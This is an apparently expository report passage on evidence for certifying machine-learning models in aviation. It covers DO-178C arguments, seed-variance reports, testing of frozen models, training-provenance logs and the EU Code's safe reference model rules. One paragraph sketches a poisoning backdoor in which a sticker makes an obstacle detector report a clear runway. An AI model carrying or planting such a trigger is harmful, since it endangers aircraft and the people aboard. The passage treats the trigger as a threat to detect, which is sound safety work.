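Moving from Level D to Level A adds 13 objectives to the primary argument and 26 to the confidence argument. In Holloway and Graydon's finished reconstruction, Level A differs from Level B only in confidence. Evidence about planning, configuration management and quality assurance all belongs to the confidence argument. It gives an assessor reason to believe the tests and reviews that show the software is correct, but doesn't show correctness itself.

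The reconstruction also shows that the whole argument assumes the requirements are right. DO-178C aims at correctness, meaning that the software meets its requirements, and software that meets the wrong requirements is not safe. Engineers outside the software team have to ensure that the requirements are right through a separate safety assessment. Holloway and Graydon also looked for reasons a given set of objectives should be sufficient, and usually found none. Members of the committee that wrote DO-178C agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary but disagreed, sometimes intensely, about why.

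One thing the reconstruction leaves open is why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures. Aviation rules set tolerable failure rates according to severity, yet the higher software levels only require developers to do more checking. Rushby's explanation uses an idea from Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood. Software is "perfect" in their sense if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. Assessors can't be sure that a program is perfect, but careful development and checking can make it more probable. The probability of failure on a given demand then has a limit:

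P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect, so the first factor is 1, and they rely on testing to show that the second is below about 1 in 1,000. If they accepted that good development brought the first factor below 1 in 10, tests would only have to show that the second was below 1 in 100. Aircraft regulators instead assume that imperfect software will fail, so the second factor is 1 and the safety claim depends entirely on the first.

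Rushby doubted that DO-178B, the edition then in force, brings the probability of imperfection for Level A software down to one in a billion. From known incidents, he thought the true failure rate might be about one in ten million hours or worse. If testing of complete aircraft accounts for a factor of 1,000, the development process might reduce the probability of imperfection to only about 1 in 10,000.

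This reasoning doesn't apply directly to a network that misses 1% of its images, because such a network is certainly imperfect. It works better if "perfect" is replaced with "meets the requirement of at most 1.5% missed". The first factor is then the chance that the training process produces a copy that fails the requirement, estimated from the ten siblings at about 7% in case B. For ordinary software, that factor is a matter of judgement, but here the company can measure it by rerunning the training process with new seeds.

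### The gap between a good process and a good product

Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, argue that standards rely on process evidence for more than it can support. Safety requirements are usually failure rates, and the strictest rates are too low to verify by testing. Standards such as DO-178B and IEC 61508 therefore accept compliance with a demanding process instead. Habli and colleagues see a "large inductive gap" between that compliance and the required failure rate, because good methods don't necessarily produce software that fails rarely enough. They cite John McDermid, who found in 2001 that the evidence did not support the assumption that stricter processes lead to lower failure rates, although he didn't consider his assessment conclusive.

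Habli and colleagues also point out that going from a failure rate to process evidence changes the subject from chance to how much an assessor knows. An engineer given a failure-rate requirement for a piece of software can usually report only that the team followed the processes for the software's level. Habli and colleagues think this may comfort a regulator but has little relevance to whether the system is safe.

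They want the developer to write an explicit argument about the product, showing how each test or analysis supports a particular safety claim. They still want process evidence, but to show that each test or analysis is trustworthy. For black-box testing, which checks a program's outputs without looking at its code, that evidence would show that the testers were independent of the designers, that the test cases covered all the safety requirements, and that the tests ran on the final code and the intended hardware.

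Defenders of the standard can point out that, according to Rushby, no crash in passenger service had been blamed on a software error as of 2011. But he listed other possible reasons for that record, including experienced companies, close supervision by aircraft makers and an industry that learns from its accidents, so it doesn't show how much DO-178B contributed. He also wrote that essentially all known failures of flight software came from wrong requirements and none from programming errors. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 fit that pattern, since flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, much as its designers had specified.

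Another reply is that Habli and colleagues describe DO-178B too narrowly. They call it highly prescriptive, while Rushby considers it a leading example of a standard that sets objectives and leaves the methods open. Holloway's count supports Rushby, since 21 of the 71 Level A objectives directly concern the software's correctness. Compliance with DO-178C therefore includes a good deal of evidence about the product. This narrows the gap for ordinary software but doesn't close it, because half of the Level A objectives belong to the confidence argument.

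DO-178C also doesn't claim to deliver a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes its warning that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate for it. The paper also quotes the standard's reason for giving no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements made during development, such as the software's structure or the rate at which testers find defects, which is that the methods its committee knew of "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". This answers the charge that the standard makes an unsupported claim, but it leaves the system's safety assessment without a failure rate for the software, and regulators still expect catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion hours.

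The warning matters for variance reports. A seed spread comes from tests, so it is better evidence than a count of defects or lines of code. But a company that uses it to predict the deployed copy's miss rate is still estimating the product's reliability from measurements made on something else during development, as those methods do. DO-178C doesn't prohibit this, though it leaves the applicant to justify the method without help from the standard.

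Daniels and Tudor take the stricter view that a reliability claim is valid only for the version tested, on the same hardware, and that any change restarts the count unless the developer can justify keeping the old data. On this view, scores for models trained with nine seeds are not evidence about a model trained with a tenth. One of their reasons is that programs store information between runs, so past successes may not predict the next result. Their example is a counter that works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. That reason doesn't apply to a detector that stores nothing between images, but their point about changed versions does, because a new seed changes practically every weight.

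### What kind of evidence the report is

The variance report doesn't qualify as a quality assurance record, because quality assurance checks whether developers followed their plans and the spread of the detector's scores doesn't show whether they did. A company could follow an excellent plan exactly and still train copies that miss anywhere from 0.5% to 5% of images. Another could train ten copies with no plan and get nearly identical scores. Quality assurance staff could still audit the experiment by checking that a company trained the ten copies it had planned to train. The record of that audit would count as process assurance, but the scores would not.

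The report comes closer to verification of the product, but only one line of it qualifies. The deployed copy's score is a test result for the software that will fly, provided that the test procedures trace back to the requirements and the test ran on the right hardware. The other nine scores are for software that nobody will install. By Holloway's criterion they can't belong to the primary argument, because the deployed copy could meet its requirement even if the other nine all failed theirs.

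The siblings can still contribute to the confidence argument in the way that Habli and colleagues recommend, by helping an assessor judge whether a test result is trustworthy. Suppose the deployed copy missed only 0.1% of its images while its siblings averaged 1.0% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Its score alone would give no reason for suspicion, but a result three standard deviations below the average would be a reason to check whether some test images had got into its training data.

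A variance report also resembles the studies that manufacturers carry out to show that a process is repeatable. A common measure is the capability index, which divides the distance between the average and the limit by three standard deviations. For the true miss rates of the detector's copies, that gives

(1.5 − 1.0) / (3 × 0.283) ≈ 0.59

Manufacturers commonly require at least 1.33. To reach that with the same average, the company would have to cut the standard deviation from 0.283 points to about 0.125. The calculation reasonably summarizes how consistently the training process meets its limit, but manufacturers use it because they ship thousands of separately made parts and can't test each one fully. The detector's company trains a network once and installs an identical copy on every aircraft. Only the copying repeats in production, and DO-178C covers that through its controls on loading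 software. Repeatable training matters only when the company trains again, as in case B.

Tool qualification is the nearest thing in DO-178C itself. Rushby explains that developers have to qualify a tool when they want to skip a check on its output. For example, a compiler can introduce errors, so developers usually test the executable object code thoroughly, but with a qualified compiler they might analyse the source code instead. On this view, the training program is a tool that turns data and a seed into weights, and qualifying it would mean trusting new weights without testing them. A variance report is natural evidence for qualification, but the detector's report would count against it, since about 7% of new copies would fail the requirement, a failure rate that would be unacceptable in a compiler.

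Training may also fail an older condition in DO-178B, which allowed qualification only for deterministic tools, meaning those that give the same output for the same input in the same environment. Training is deterministic in principle if the seed counts as part of the input, but Chang and colleagues got a noticeably different language model when they repeated a run with the same seed.

A variance report fits best as evidence about the repeatability of the training process, used in the confidence argument, though none of these categories fits completely and none of DO-178C's 71 objectives calls for such a report. Rushby would class it as process evidence, because it concerns how the company builds its networks. But process evidence is a much wider category than process assurance, which covers only the audit of the developers' work. The company would have to propose the report in its Plan for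 Software Aspects of Certification and agree with the authority on what it may be used to show. If the company wanted it to replace part of the product testing, it would have to show that the report serves the same purposes as the tests it replaces. Rushby warns that this is hard when a standard doesn't record its purposes. The most demanding coverage tests, for example, seem intended to exercise the code thoroughly, but they also force developers to write detailed requirements and help to reveal code that no requirement calls for, and sibling scores would do none of these things.

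EASA's concept paper on machine learning gives the evidence a clearer place by distinguishing the stability of the learning algorithm from the stability of the trained model. The algorithm's stability is how little the resulting model changes when the training changes, and the paper lists random initial weights among the sources of variation. The trained model's stability is how little its output changes when its input changes slightly. A variance report is evidence about the algorithm's stability but not the model's. The paper is still early guidance, so an applicant can't rely on this distinction as it could on a published rule.

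### What an auditor would need to see

Quality assurance staff can audit a seed experiment only if there is a plan to compare it with. Before the first run, the company would have to write down the number of runs, the versions of the data and code, the test images, the measure of success and the rule for ending each run. That rule can affect the spread of results, as Le and Cao's stopping rule did. An auditor would also want to know who chose the seeds. If the assessor supplies them after approving the plan, the company can't try out seeds in private and put only good ones into the plan.

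The report would have to include every run. Suppose the company trained twenty copies from the same process, with the usual average of 1.0% and standard deviation of 0.3 points, but reported only the best ten. Those ten would average about 0.77%, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.18 points. The limit of 1.5% would appear to be about four standard deviations above the average instead of one and two-thirds. The formula for the worth of sibling results would value the ten copies at about 2,900 test images instead of 1,235. Nothing in the ten scores would reveal the omission. The company also needs a rule for runs that break down, which should let it repeat a run after a power cut but require it to report a run whose error never came down.

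The plan also has to state how the company will choose the copy that flies. If it picks the best, as in case C, the report should show the ranking and include the second test on fresh images. The company would need to keep the results for individual images so an assessor can see which obstacles every copy misses.

### Connecting the report to the weights that fly

All of this describes a family of models, but the aircraft carries one file of weights. That file fits DO-178C's category of parameter data item, which is data that influences how the software behaves without changing its executable code. Developers manage such an item separately, with its own version, and from Level D upward they must show that it is correct and complete. The company can identify the file by its hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes if any part of the file changes. If the variance report lists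 the hash of each model's weights beside its score, anyone can check which score belongs to the installed weights.

Companies often convert a network after training, for instance by storing its weights with fewer digits so that it runs faster on the aircraft's computer. The converted file has a different hash and may make slightly different mistakes. The company therefore needs test results for the converted file on the target computer, and it can meaningfully compare them with the siblings' results only if it converts and tests the siblings in the same way.

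In the conformity review, the last check before release, the reviewers confirm that the records are complete, that the executable object code is under control and that the company can regenerate it from its archives. Regeneration is straightforward for ordinary code, because the same compiler and source produce the same program. If the company archives a network's weights as the source, it can regenerate the product by copying a file. If it archives only the data, the training program and the seed, it has to train again and, as in case B, may get a different model.

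An archived file and its hash show which weights are on the aircraft, but not where they came from. The company might have trained them on the test images, or continued training them after the run described in the report. Auditors could read the training logs, but the company wrote them. Repeating the run wouldn't establish where the weights came from either, because even a faithful repeat may produce different weights.

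*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method for checking such a claim without repeating the whole run. Before training begins, the system records the initial weights, a hash of the program that performs each training step, and a number valid for only one attempt. At every step, it then records fingerprints of the weights before and after the step, a fingerprint of the optimizer's internal state (the running totals that training uses to adjust its steps), and a hash of the training examples. Each record includes a hash of the previous one, so altering an early entry invalidates everything after it.

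The fingerprint must take little compute because the system calculates it at every step. The system multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed matrix with fewer columns and stores a hash of the product. Liu and Sharma show that weight changes that don't alter the product must be spread over many weights, which makes them easier to catch by checking a few weights at random.

To catch false steps, the system replays a random sample of them, about 1% in the experiments. It picks each one after recording the step's results, so the trainer can't behave honestly just on the steps it expects to be checked. A replay starts from the saved state just before the step and repeats the calculation. Rounding differences have only one step to grow, which avoids the problem with repeating whole runs. Afterwards, a verifier computes the fingerprint of the final weights, finds it in the chain of records, and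 checks that the chain is intact and that the sampled steps matched their replays.

Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights. When they secretly added, removed or replaced training data, the method detected the change almost every time at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model. For the largest model, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. They found the alternatives less practical because full cryptographic proofs of every step are too slow for large networks, and statistical tests of whether a model has seen certain data can't reliably detect undeclared training data.

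The chance of catching false steps depends on how many there are. If the system replays 1% of steps at random, it misses a single false step 99% of the time. The chance of missing every false step falls to 37% when there are 100 of them and to about 1% when there are 460. A company that added one extra step using the test images would therefore probably pass the replay check, and an assessor who worries about this should ask for a higher sampling rate. The fast version of the system also assumes that the trainer can't take apart or imitate the disguised program that signs the records. Liu and Sharma present this as an engineering assumption and offer a slower cryptographic alternative.

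The single-use number is as valuable to a variance report as the record of the training steps. The verifier registers one attempt per number and rejects any attempt the trainer abandons. If the assessor registers ten numbers for ten planned seeds, the company can't drop two poor runs without leaving two gaps in the record. It could still train other copies privately beforehand, but if the assessor chooses the seeds after fixing the plan, the company can't use those private runs to select which ones to report. The certificate for the deployed copy would then link one of the ten runs to the weights on the aircraft. It would prove how the company trained those weights, but their miss rate would still have to come from tests.

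## Whether testing the frozen model makes evidence from its siblings redundant

DO-178C has no fixed place for a variance report, and once the deployed copy has been tested on 10,000 images, its siblings' results get only about 11% of the weight in the estimate of the deployed copy's miss rate. An assessor might therefore ask the company to submit only the deployed copy's test.

### The case for testing only the frozen model

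Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, argue along these lines for a runway detector built at Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft. They start from the premise that a frozen network is deterministic. As good internal practice, they recommend keeping the records a developer needs to repeat a training run, including the training data, initial weights, seeds, software versions and logs. For certification, however, they consider it sufficient to have the architecture, settings and weights needed to run the model, along with a certification dataset, which is a test set that the developers never see. With these an assessor can rebuild the model and check its performance. The same training data could have produced many different models, and they think records of training may matter less for approval.

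They compare this to hardware certification, which judges a part by how it performs. Their case is arguably stronger than the comparison suggests, because manufactured parts vary slightly while every aircraft gets the same weights.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, gives the reasoning in probabilistic form. A frozen model f answers a given input x either correctly every time or incorrectly every time. Let 1_f(x) be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let P(x) be the probability that x occurs in service. Then

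P(failure of f) = Σ 1_f(x) · P(x)

The only randomness in this formula is in which inputs occur. The seed helped determine f, but neither the seed nor any model other than f appears in the sum. If an assessor knew the sum exactly, scores from any number of sibling models could not change it.

No assessor knows this sum exactly. Pai points out that a model's error on unseen inputs can only be bounded with some probability. The redundancy argument can therefore fail if the bound is too loose for the requirement, if P(x) in service differs from P(x) in the test set, or if the test results helped to choose f. It also fails if the requirement concerns something other than this sum.

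### Failure rates too low for a direct test

The safety analysis in Durand and colleagues' example allows the runway detector one failure in 10,000 approaches. Their certification set has 3,488 images from nine flights, while a direct test at 99% confidence would take about 46,000 approaches without a failure. They instead use an algorithm that chooses simulated approaches, concentrating on the boundary between success and failure, and fits a simple statistical model to estimate the failure probability. They stopped it after 33 rounds to illustrate what an applicant could do about a bad result. The estimate was 0.0058, 58 times the limit. One of their remedies is to switch the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it would meet the limit.

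Siblings add almost nothing to an estimate like this, because each one would need as much simulated testing as the deployed copy. A company with the resources to test ten copies thoroughly could instead test the deployed copy ten times as much.

Sibling models can still help testers find failures. If several siblings fail on steep approaches into a low sun, testers have a reason to test the deployed model on them. Its own results would then go into the safety case.

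Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate that uses neither siblings nor access to the weights. An authority sets an acceptable failure probability and a range of input variations, and a statistical tool computes an upper bound on the model's failure rate within that range. After any material update, the developer has to sample the new version from scratch. They illustrate the method with an automatic braking system for cars and a limit of one failure in a billion hours. A standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of samples in advance:

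n ≥ ln(1/α) / (2t²)

Here t is the margin of error and α is the accepted chance of a wrong result. For a margin of one in a billion and α = 0.01, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. That is 500 million times the 4.6 billion failure-free tests that the simpler calculation requires.

The tool's estimates also depend on the assumption that, when an input is varied slightly, the model's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer follows a bell curve (after a transformation if necessary). The tool calculates the failure probability from the tail of that curve. Its estimates came within 1% of exact counts on networks of 300 neurons, but that doesn't show that the curve is accurate for failures as rare as one in a billion. The tool also starts only from images that the model classifies correctly, so it leaves out the model's mistakes on the original images.

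*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues, citing EASA's concept paper, that no finite test set can certify correct behaviour over a very large input space. This is true, and it also applies to ten finite test sets for ten siblings. The paper turns to mathematical proof instead, which has worked for small collision-avoidance networks but takes exponentially more computing as networks grow.

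### Conditions that differ from the test set

*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report written partly to inform the FAA, describes test data as a stand-in for the inputs a model will receive in use, because nobody knows the true distribution of those inputs. Test results are a good guide to performance in use only if the test data are independent of the training data and both represent the operating environment. The report gives time of day and weather as examples of conditions that may differ between data collection and use.

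Such a change alters P(x) but not 1_f(x) in Pai's formula, so even an exact miss rate for clear weather doesn't carry over to fog.

Durand and colleagues reduce this problem for airports by training on every runway where they expect the aircraft to land, including those at 65 airports and their alternates. If the airline later added an airport, the deployed model's test score might not apply there. Its siblings would help little, because they would not have trained on the new runway either.

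The company can test the deployed copy on any foggy images it uses to test the siblings, and without foggy images it has no sibling results in fog either. The siblings matter most when the company has some foggy images but too few to settle the question.

### Thirty foggy images

Suppose the detector is allowed to miss at most 10% of obstacles in fog, and the assessor wants to be 95% sure that it meets this limit. The company has only 30 foggy test images. It picks one of its ten copies at random for deployment, as in case A, and that copy misses none of the 30. A copy with a true miss rate of 10% would do this only 4.2% of the time (0.9³⁰), so the deployed copy passes.

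The company then runs the other nine copies on the same images. They miss 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 6, 8, 9 and 13. The mean is 6, or 20%, and the standard deviation is about 12 percentage points. Subtracting the test noise leaves a standard deviation of 10 points for the real differences between copies. By the earlier formula, the siblings' results count as 15 test images, three of them missed. Adding the deployed copy's own 30 images gives three misses in 45.

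| | Own test only | With siblings' results |
|---|---|---|
| Expected miss rate in fog | 3.1% | 6.7% |
| Probability that the copy meets the 10% limit | 96% | 83% |
| Foggy images without a miss needed for 95% | 28 | 47 |

The middle column assumes that the assessor initially considered every miss rate equally likely. An assessor who would have approved the deployed copy on its own test should now ask for 17 more foggy images, even though neither the copy nor its result has changed. Seven of its nine siblings missed more than 10%, so bad copies are evidently common in fog, and a run of 30 images without a miss is more likely to be partly luck.

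The conclusion depends heavily on the spread, which nine scores estimate only roughly. If the real standard deviation were 15 points, the siblings would provide only as much evidence as about six images, and the probability of meeting the limit would return to about 96%. The copies were also all tested on the same 30 images. If the fog in those images happened to be unusually thick, the siblings' average would be too high, and the calculation would underrate the deployed copy.

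Sibling results are less useful for excusing a deployed copy that does badly. Suppose the deployed copy missed three of the 30 images while its siblings missed about one each. To argue that the three misses were bad luck, the company would first have to show that its copies hardly differ in fog. With a true miss rate of 4%, chance alone gives scores on 30 images a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points, which would hide a real spread of two points. A test this small can reveal a large spread between copies but can't show that the spread is small.

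Where fog remains a problem, the company could also add a monitor that recognises fog and stops the aircraft from relying on the detector. Agogino and colleagues recommend this kind of filtering for inputs outside a model's intended conditions.

### Test sets that helped to choose the model

A score is a fair estimate only if nobody used the test set to develop or select the model. In Durand and colleagues' scheme, a separate certification team holds back part of every new batch of data. Developers hand over a model and get back its results. If the model fails, the team may describe the conditions in which it failed, but it keeps the images, because developers could otherwise train on them and fit the certification set. Developers still learn something about the set from each round of testing, so the protection weakens over many rounds.

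This requirement also weakens the claim that the model and the certification dataset are sufficient. Durand and colleagues want the applicant to confirm that no certification image contributed to the model's development. Besides the dataset and weights, that requires a record of the training data or of who had access to the test images. Liu and Sharma's method for recording a training run could provide such a record, since it allows exact queries about whether particular data were included.

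If the company chooses its best copy by test score, as in case C, that copy's score is slightly too good because of regression to the mean. An assessor can correct for this without seeing the other scores, but has to know how many copies the company tested. Suppose the best copy missed 54 of its 10,000 images. If it were the only copy tested, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate would be about 0.68%. If it were the best of ten, the assessor could use a 99.5% limit instead, about 0.76%. Each of the ten copies then has at most a 0.5% chance of exceeding its limit, so there is at most a 5% chance that any of them does, whichever one the company picks. Even for the best of a thousand copies, a test this large would give a limit of about 0.89%, well below 1.5%.

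The siblings' scores don't reveal every kind of overfitting to the test set. If the company spent months adjusting the learning rate and the mix of training images while watching the certification score, all ten copies would share the adjusted settings. Their scores could all be too high by a similar amount, and the spread between them might look normal, so only a test on new images would expose the problem.

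### Choosing the best seed

Researchers disagree about whether developers may choose a model by its seed. Le and Cao consider the argument that a developer can pick the copy with the highest certified robustness, since the proofs concern that copy and not the architecture. They reject it because it treats the seed as a setting to tune after validation, which they call unsound. They also argue that if changing the seed produces a huge improvement, there is little reason to believe that the model has learned the real structure of the problem.

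Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, takes nearly the opposite view, that the seed "can and should be optimized" like any other setting. He considers it safe to train several copies and keep the one that does best on the validation set. He objects to other uses of seeds, and found ones he considers risky in 48 of the 85 language-processing papers he reviewed. Half of those 48 papers fixed a single seed, and the other half compared architectures by varying only the seed.

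The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Bethard's developer chooses a copy on validation data and can then report its result on separate test data, while Le and Cao object to a developer choosing a copy by its verification result and then reporting that same result.

*Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) supports Le and Cao more directly. It describes tuning the seed as the extreme case of over-tuning and says the potential for misuse is greater than any benefit. But it is about algorithms that will run again with other seeds, where settings that did well with one seed may do badly with the next. This applies to a company like Dietterich's email firm, which ships the learning algorithm, but not to the runway detector, which never uses another seed after training.

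A formal certificate proves that no change of up to ε to a particular input alters a particular network's answer, so its validity doesn't depend on how the developer chose the network. If the developer trained a thousand networks and kept the one with the most proofs, each of those proofs would still be valid, because selection biases estimates, and these proofs aren't estimates.

The certificate has other limits. It shows that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. It applies only to the network the verifier analysed, so a company that converts the weights for the aircraft's computer would need new proofs for the converted version. Verifiers also make mistakes. Le and Cao cite a benchmark on rounding errors in which 3% of verdicts were wrong.

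The selection problem arises when the company extends the result to other inputs. If the verifier proves the best of ten copies robust at 90 of 100 images, the company can claim robustness at those 90, but 90% probably overestimates the rate for new images. In Le and Cao's experiments, a copy's advantage carried over almost completely to other MNIST digits but much less reliably to other Mars images. As in case C, the company can correct for this by testing the chosen copy on new images. If the verifier again proved it robust at 90 of 100, the 95% interval for images of the same kind would be about 82% to 95%.

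Le and Cao doubt that more test data would solve the problem, because the variation in certified robustness comes mostly from real differences between models. This is a good objection when the claim is about a training method, since more test data doesn't make the method's models more alike. But more test data is what we need to support a claim about one chosen model.

Their second reason, that a lucky seed may not reflect real learning, also matters if the company retrains the model. The proofs for a lucky copy remain valid, but the company shouldn't expect a retrained copy to do as well. The siblings' results show how large the drop might be.

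### Properties without a direct test

Some requirements concern what the training process would have done in other circumstances. Differential privacy, a formal limit on how much a model can reveal about any one person's data, is the clearest example. A training process M satisfies it if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible models. Small values of ε and δ mean strong privacy. The probabilities cover the randomness in training, so the definition doesn't apply to a single frozen model at all.

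Ten siblings are repeated draws from M, but they all come from the same dataset D, and the definition compares D with D′. Even with many models trained on each dataset, the company could show at most that the process breaks the limit for that pair, not that it keeps the limit for every pair. Developers instead have to prove the property mathematically from the design of the algorithm.

Resistance to poisoned training data (examples an attacker has altered) raises a similar difficulty. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) aims to certify how a model would behave after any permitted change to its training data. According to the paper, this requires reasoning about the whole training process, whereas certifying a finished model against altered inputs does not.

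Poisoning can also leave a defect in the frozen model that is testable in principle but hard to find. Suppose an attacker adds training images in which obstacles carry a small yellow sticker and the label reads "clear runway". The detector may learn to ignore any obstacle with the sticker, and ordinary test images would not reveal this. All ten siblings would probably share the defect, as with the ink marks in the skin lesion images, so their agreement would not be reassuring. Inspecting the training data would be a better way to look for it.

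### Separate certificates for data, training and model

The examples above suggest collecting evidence about training as well as about the finished model. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*, propose separate certification of the training data, the training process and the model. Each has its own requirement and its own method of collecting evidence. They apply the scheme to a network that detects malware and has to withstand attackers who disguise their programs:

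| What they certify | Requirement | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | No poisoned examples in the training set | A detection method flagged none | Pass |
| Training process | Use of two techniques that strengthen a model against attack | The training code and saved checkpoints showed neither | Fail |
| Model | Detects more than 95% of disguised malware | Detected none | Fail |

Anisetti and colleagues acknowledge that the model might appear to be the only factor that matters. They answer that the three results together help users understand the outcome, since the missing techniques explain why the model failed. This explanation is useful to a developer who wants to repair the detector, but it doesn't change the verdict, because a detector that misses all disguised malware fails regardless of the other two results.

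Their case for three certificates would be stronger if the model had passed its test while the process had failed. A model that resists attacks without training against them might be robust, or the testers' attacks might have been too weak. The process failure would then give the assessor a reason to try stronger attacks before accepting the test result. A variance report would fit under the training process in their scheme, although they collect evidence about that process by inspecting it rather than repeating it.

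They allow an authority either to issue a certificate for each part or to merge the three results by predefined rules, but they don't specify the rules. A proposal for low-criticality aircraft systems, *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025), merges scores for four processes, including planning and development, into a weighted sum:

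S = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + w₄S₄

A sum like this lets good work in one area offset poor work in another. With equal weights, three perfect scores and one of 0.4 give a total of 0.85. If the 0.4 were for testing the model, an excellent variance report and careful planning could hide the fact that the detector misses too many obstacles. An authority could prevent this by setting a minimum for each process as well as for the total.

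ED-324/ARP6983, the aviation standard for machine learning that the industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE were still writing in September 2025, also covers both development and the finished product. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), it follows a W-shaped sequence, in which the first V covers design and validation and the second covers implementation and verification on the hardware that will run the model.

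Cryptographic proofs that a developer followed a prescribed training procedure would make certificates for the training process harder to fake. But as *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) points out, these proofs don't directly certify that the resulting model works on new data, so they couldn't replace the certificate for the model.

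## How regulators and developers carry evidence between models

Regulators and AI developers already use test results for one model in decisions about another. The two models usually differ by further training or by design, because few developers train a large model twice just to change the seed. A rule that lets results carry over shows that an institution accepts them as evidence, not that the second model behaves like the first. Whether it does depends on conditions such as a shared training process and the same conditions of use.

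### Safe reference models in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025 (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Appendix 2 of that chapter allows a developer to treat a new model more lightly if it is about as safe as a "safe reference model", an older model that already has an accepted assessment (European Commission, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025).

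The developer makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk. Four risks always apply: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, loss of human control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. A model may serve as the reference for one of them if it meets three conditions:

1. It went on the market before the Code's publication, or it has completed the full risk assessment, the developer has found its risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report on it.
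2. The developer has enough insight into its architecture, capabilities, propensities (behavioural tendencies), affordances (such as access to tools) and safety mitigations. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models, and for others only if the developer has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

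The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under three further conditions:

1. After identifying the risks, the developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. Its scores on relevant, up-to-date, light-weight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
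3. The developer knows of no difference in the characteristics listed above that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other grounds to expect one.

The developer must also include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, for example from measurement errors or missing information about the reference model, but the appendix doesn't specify how wide. The conditions above follow the PDF version. The Future of Life Institute's web copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, words two of them differently. It requires benchmarks of both general and risk-specific capabilities, and it leaves architecture and affordances out of the third condition.

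If a model qualifies, its developer doesn't need independent external evaluators before release, and doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access afterward or publish a summary of the model's safety report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer also doesn't have to update the safety report every six months. The developer still has to test the model, assess its risks and send the AI Office a report that justifies the comparison.

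Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk by the founder of the risk management organisation SaferAI, says that if a developer trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, shows that Opus is safe and applies similar mitigations to the other two, it will have very little left to do specifically for them. These models differ by design, and Opus is the most capable, so evidence about it can reasonably cover the others for a risk that grows with capability, such as help with building a weapon. The evidence carries over less well for loss of control, which also depends on how a model tends to behave. A less capable model may also be easier to talk out of a refusal.

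If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference for the models that relied on it, or to complete every step it skipped for them. Its other duties continue in the meantime. For example, it must update its safety report within a reasonable time if it has grounds to think that its case for the model no longer holds.

The first condition for reference models has a weak point because a model released before July 2025 can qualify without a full assessment under the Code. The third condition excludes older models with known problems, but it can't exclude models whose problems nobody looked for.

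The appendix also leaves unclear whether a model that skipped some steps can later serve as a reference. The six-month rule describes those steps as parts of the full assessment, which suggests that such a model hasn't completed it and can't qualify. If such models can serve as references, small differences may add up. If five successive models each scored two points higher than the last, the fifth would score ten points above the one that external evaluators tested.

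### Two siblings under the Code

The Code's conditions don't mention seeds. Suppose a developer trains a language model twice, changing only the seed, gives the first model a full assessment, and wants to release the second as similarly safe. The first condition is easy to meet because both models could cause harm in the same ways. The third is also easy to meet because the only known difference is the seed, which gives no reason to expect the second model to be more dangerous. The third condition is close to exchangeability, since it requires that nothing known in advance suggests the new model is worse.

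The second condition is hard to meet even when the copies are equally capable, because each is as likely as the other to score higher on a given benchmark. Ignoring ties, with five unrelated benchmarks and no margin of error, the second copy has only a 1 in 32 chance of scoring no higher than the first on all five and so counting as at least as safe. A margin is therefore necessary, but a wide one lets more capable models meet the condition.

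Suppose a benchmark contains 200 questions from a larger pool, and the reference model would answer 60% of that pool correctly. The choice of questions then gives a score a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, and the difference between two scores has one of about 4.9 points if the errors are independent. The developer could accept the new model unless it scores significantly higher than the reference (the lenient rule), or only if the scores give 95% confidence that it is less than five points better (the strict rule). The table shows how often a new model would pass.

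| Questions | Rule | Equally capable sibling | Model that is five points better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Lenient | 95% | 74% |
| 200 | Strict | 27% | 5% |
| 2,000 | Lenient | 95% | 5% |
| 2,000 | Strict | 94% | 5% |

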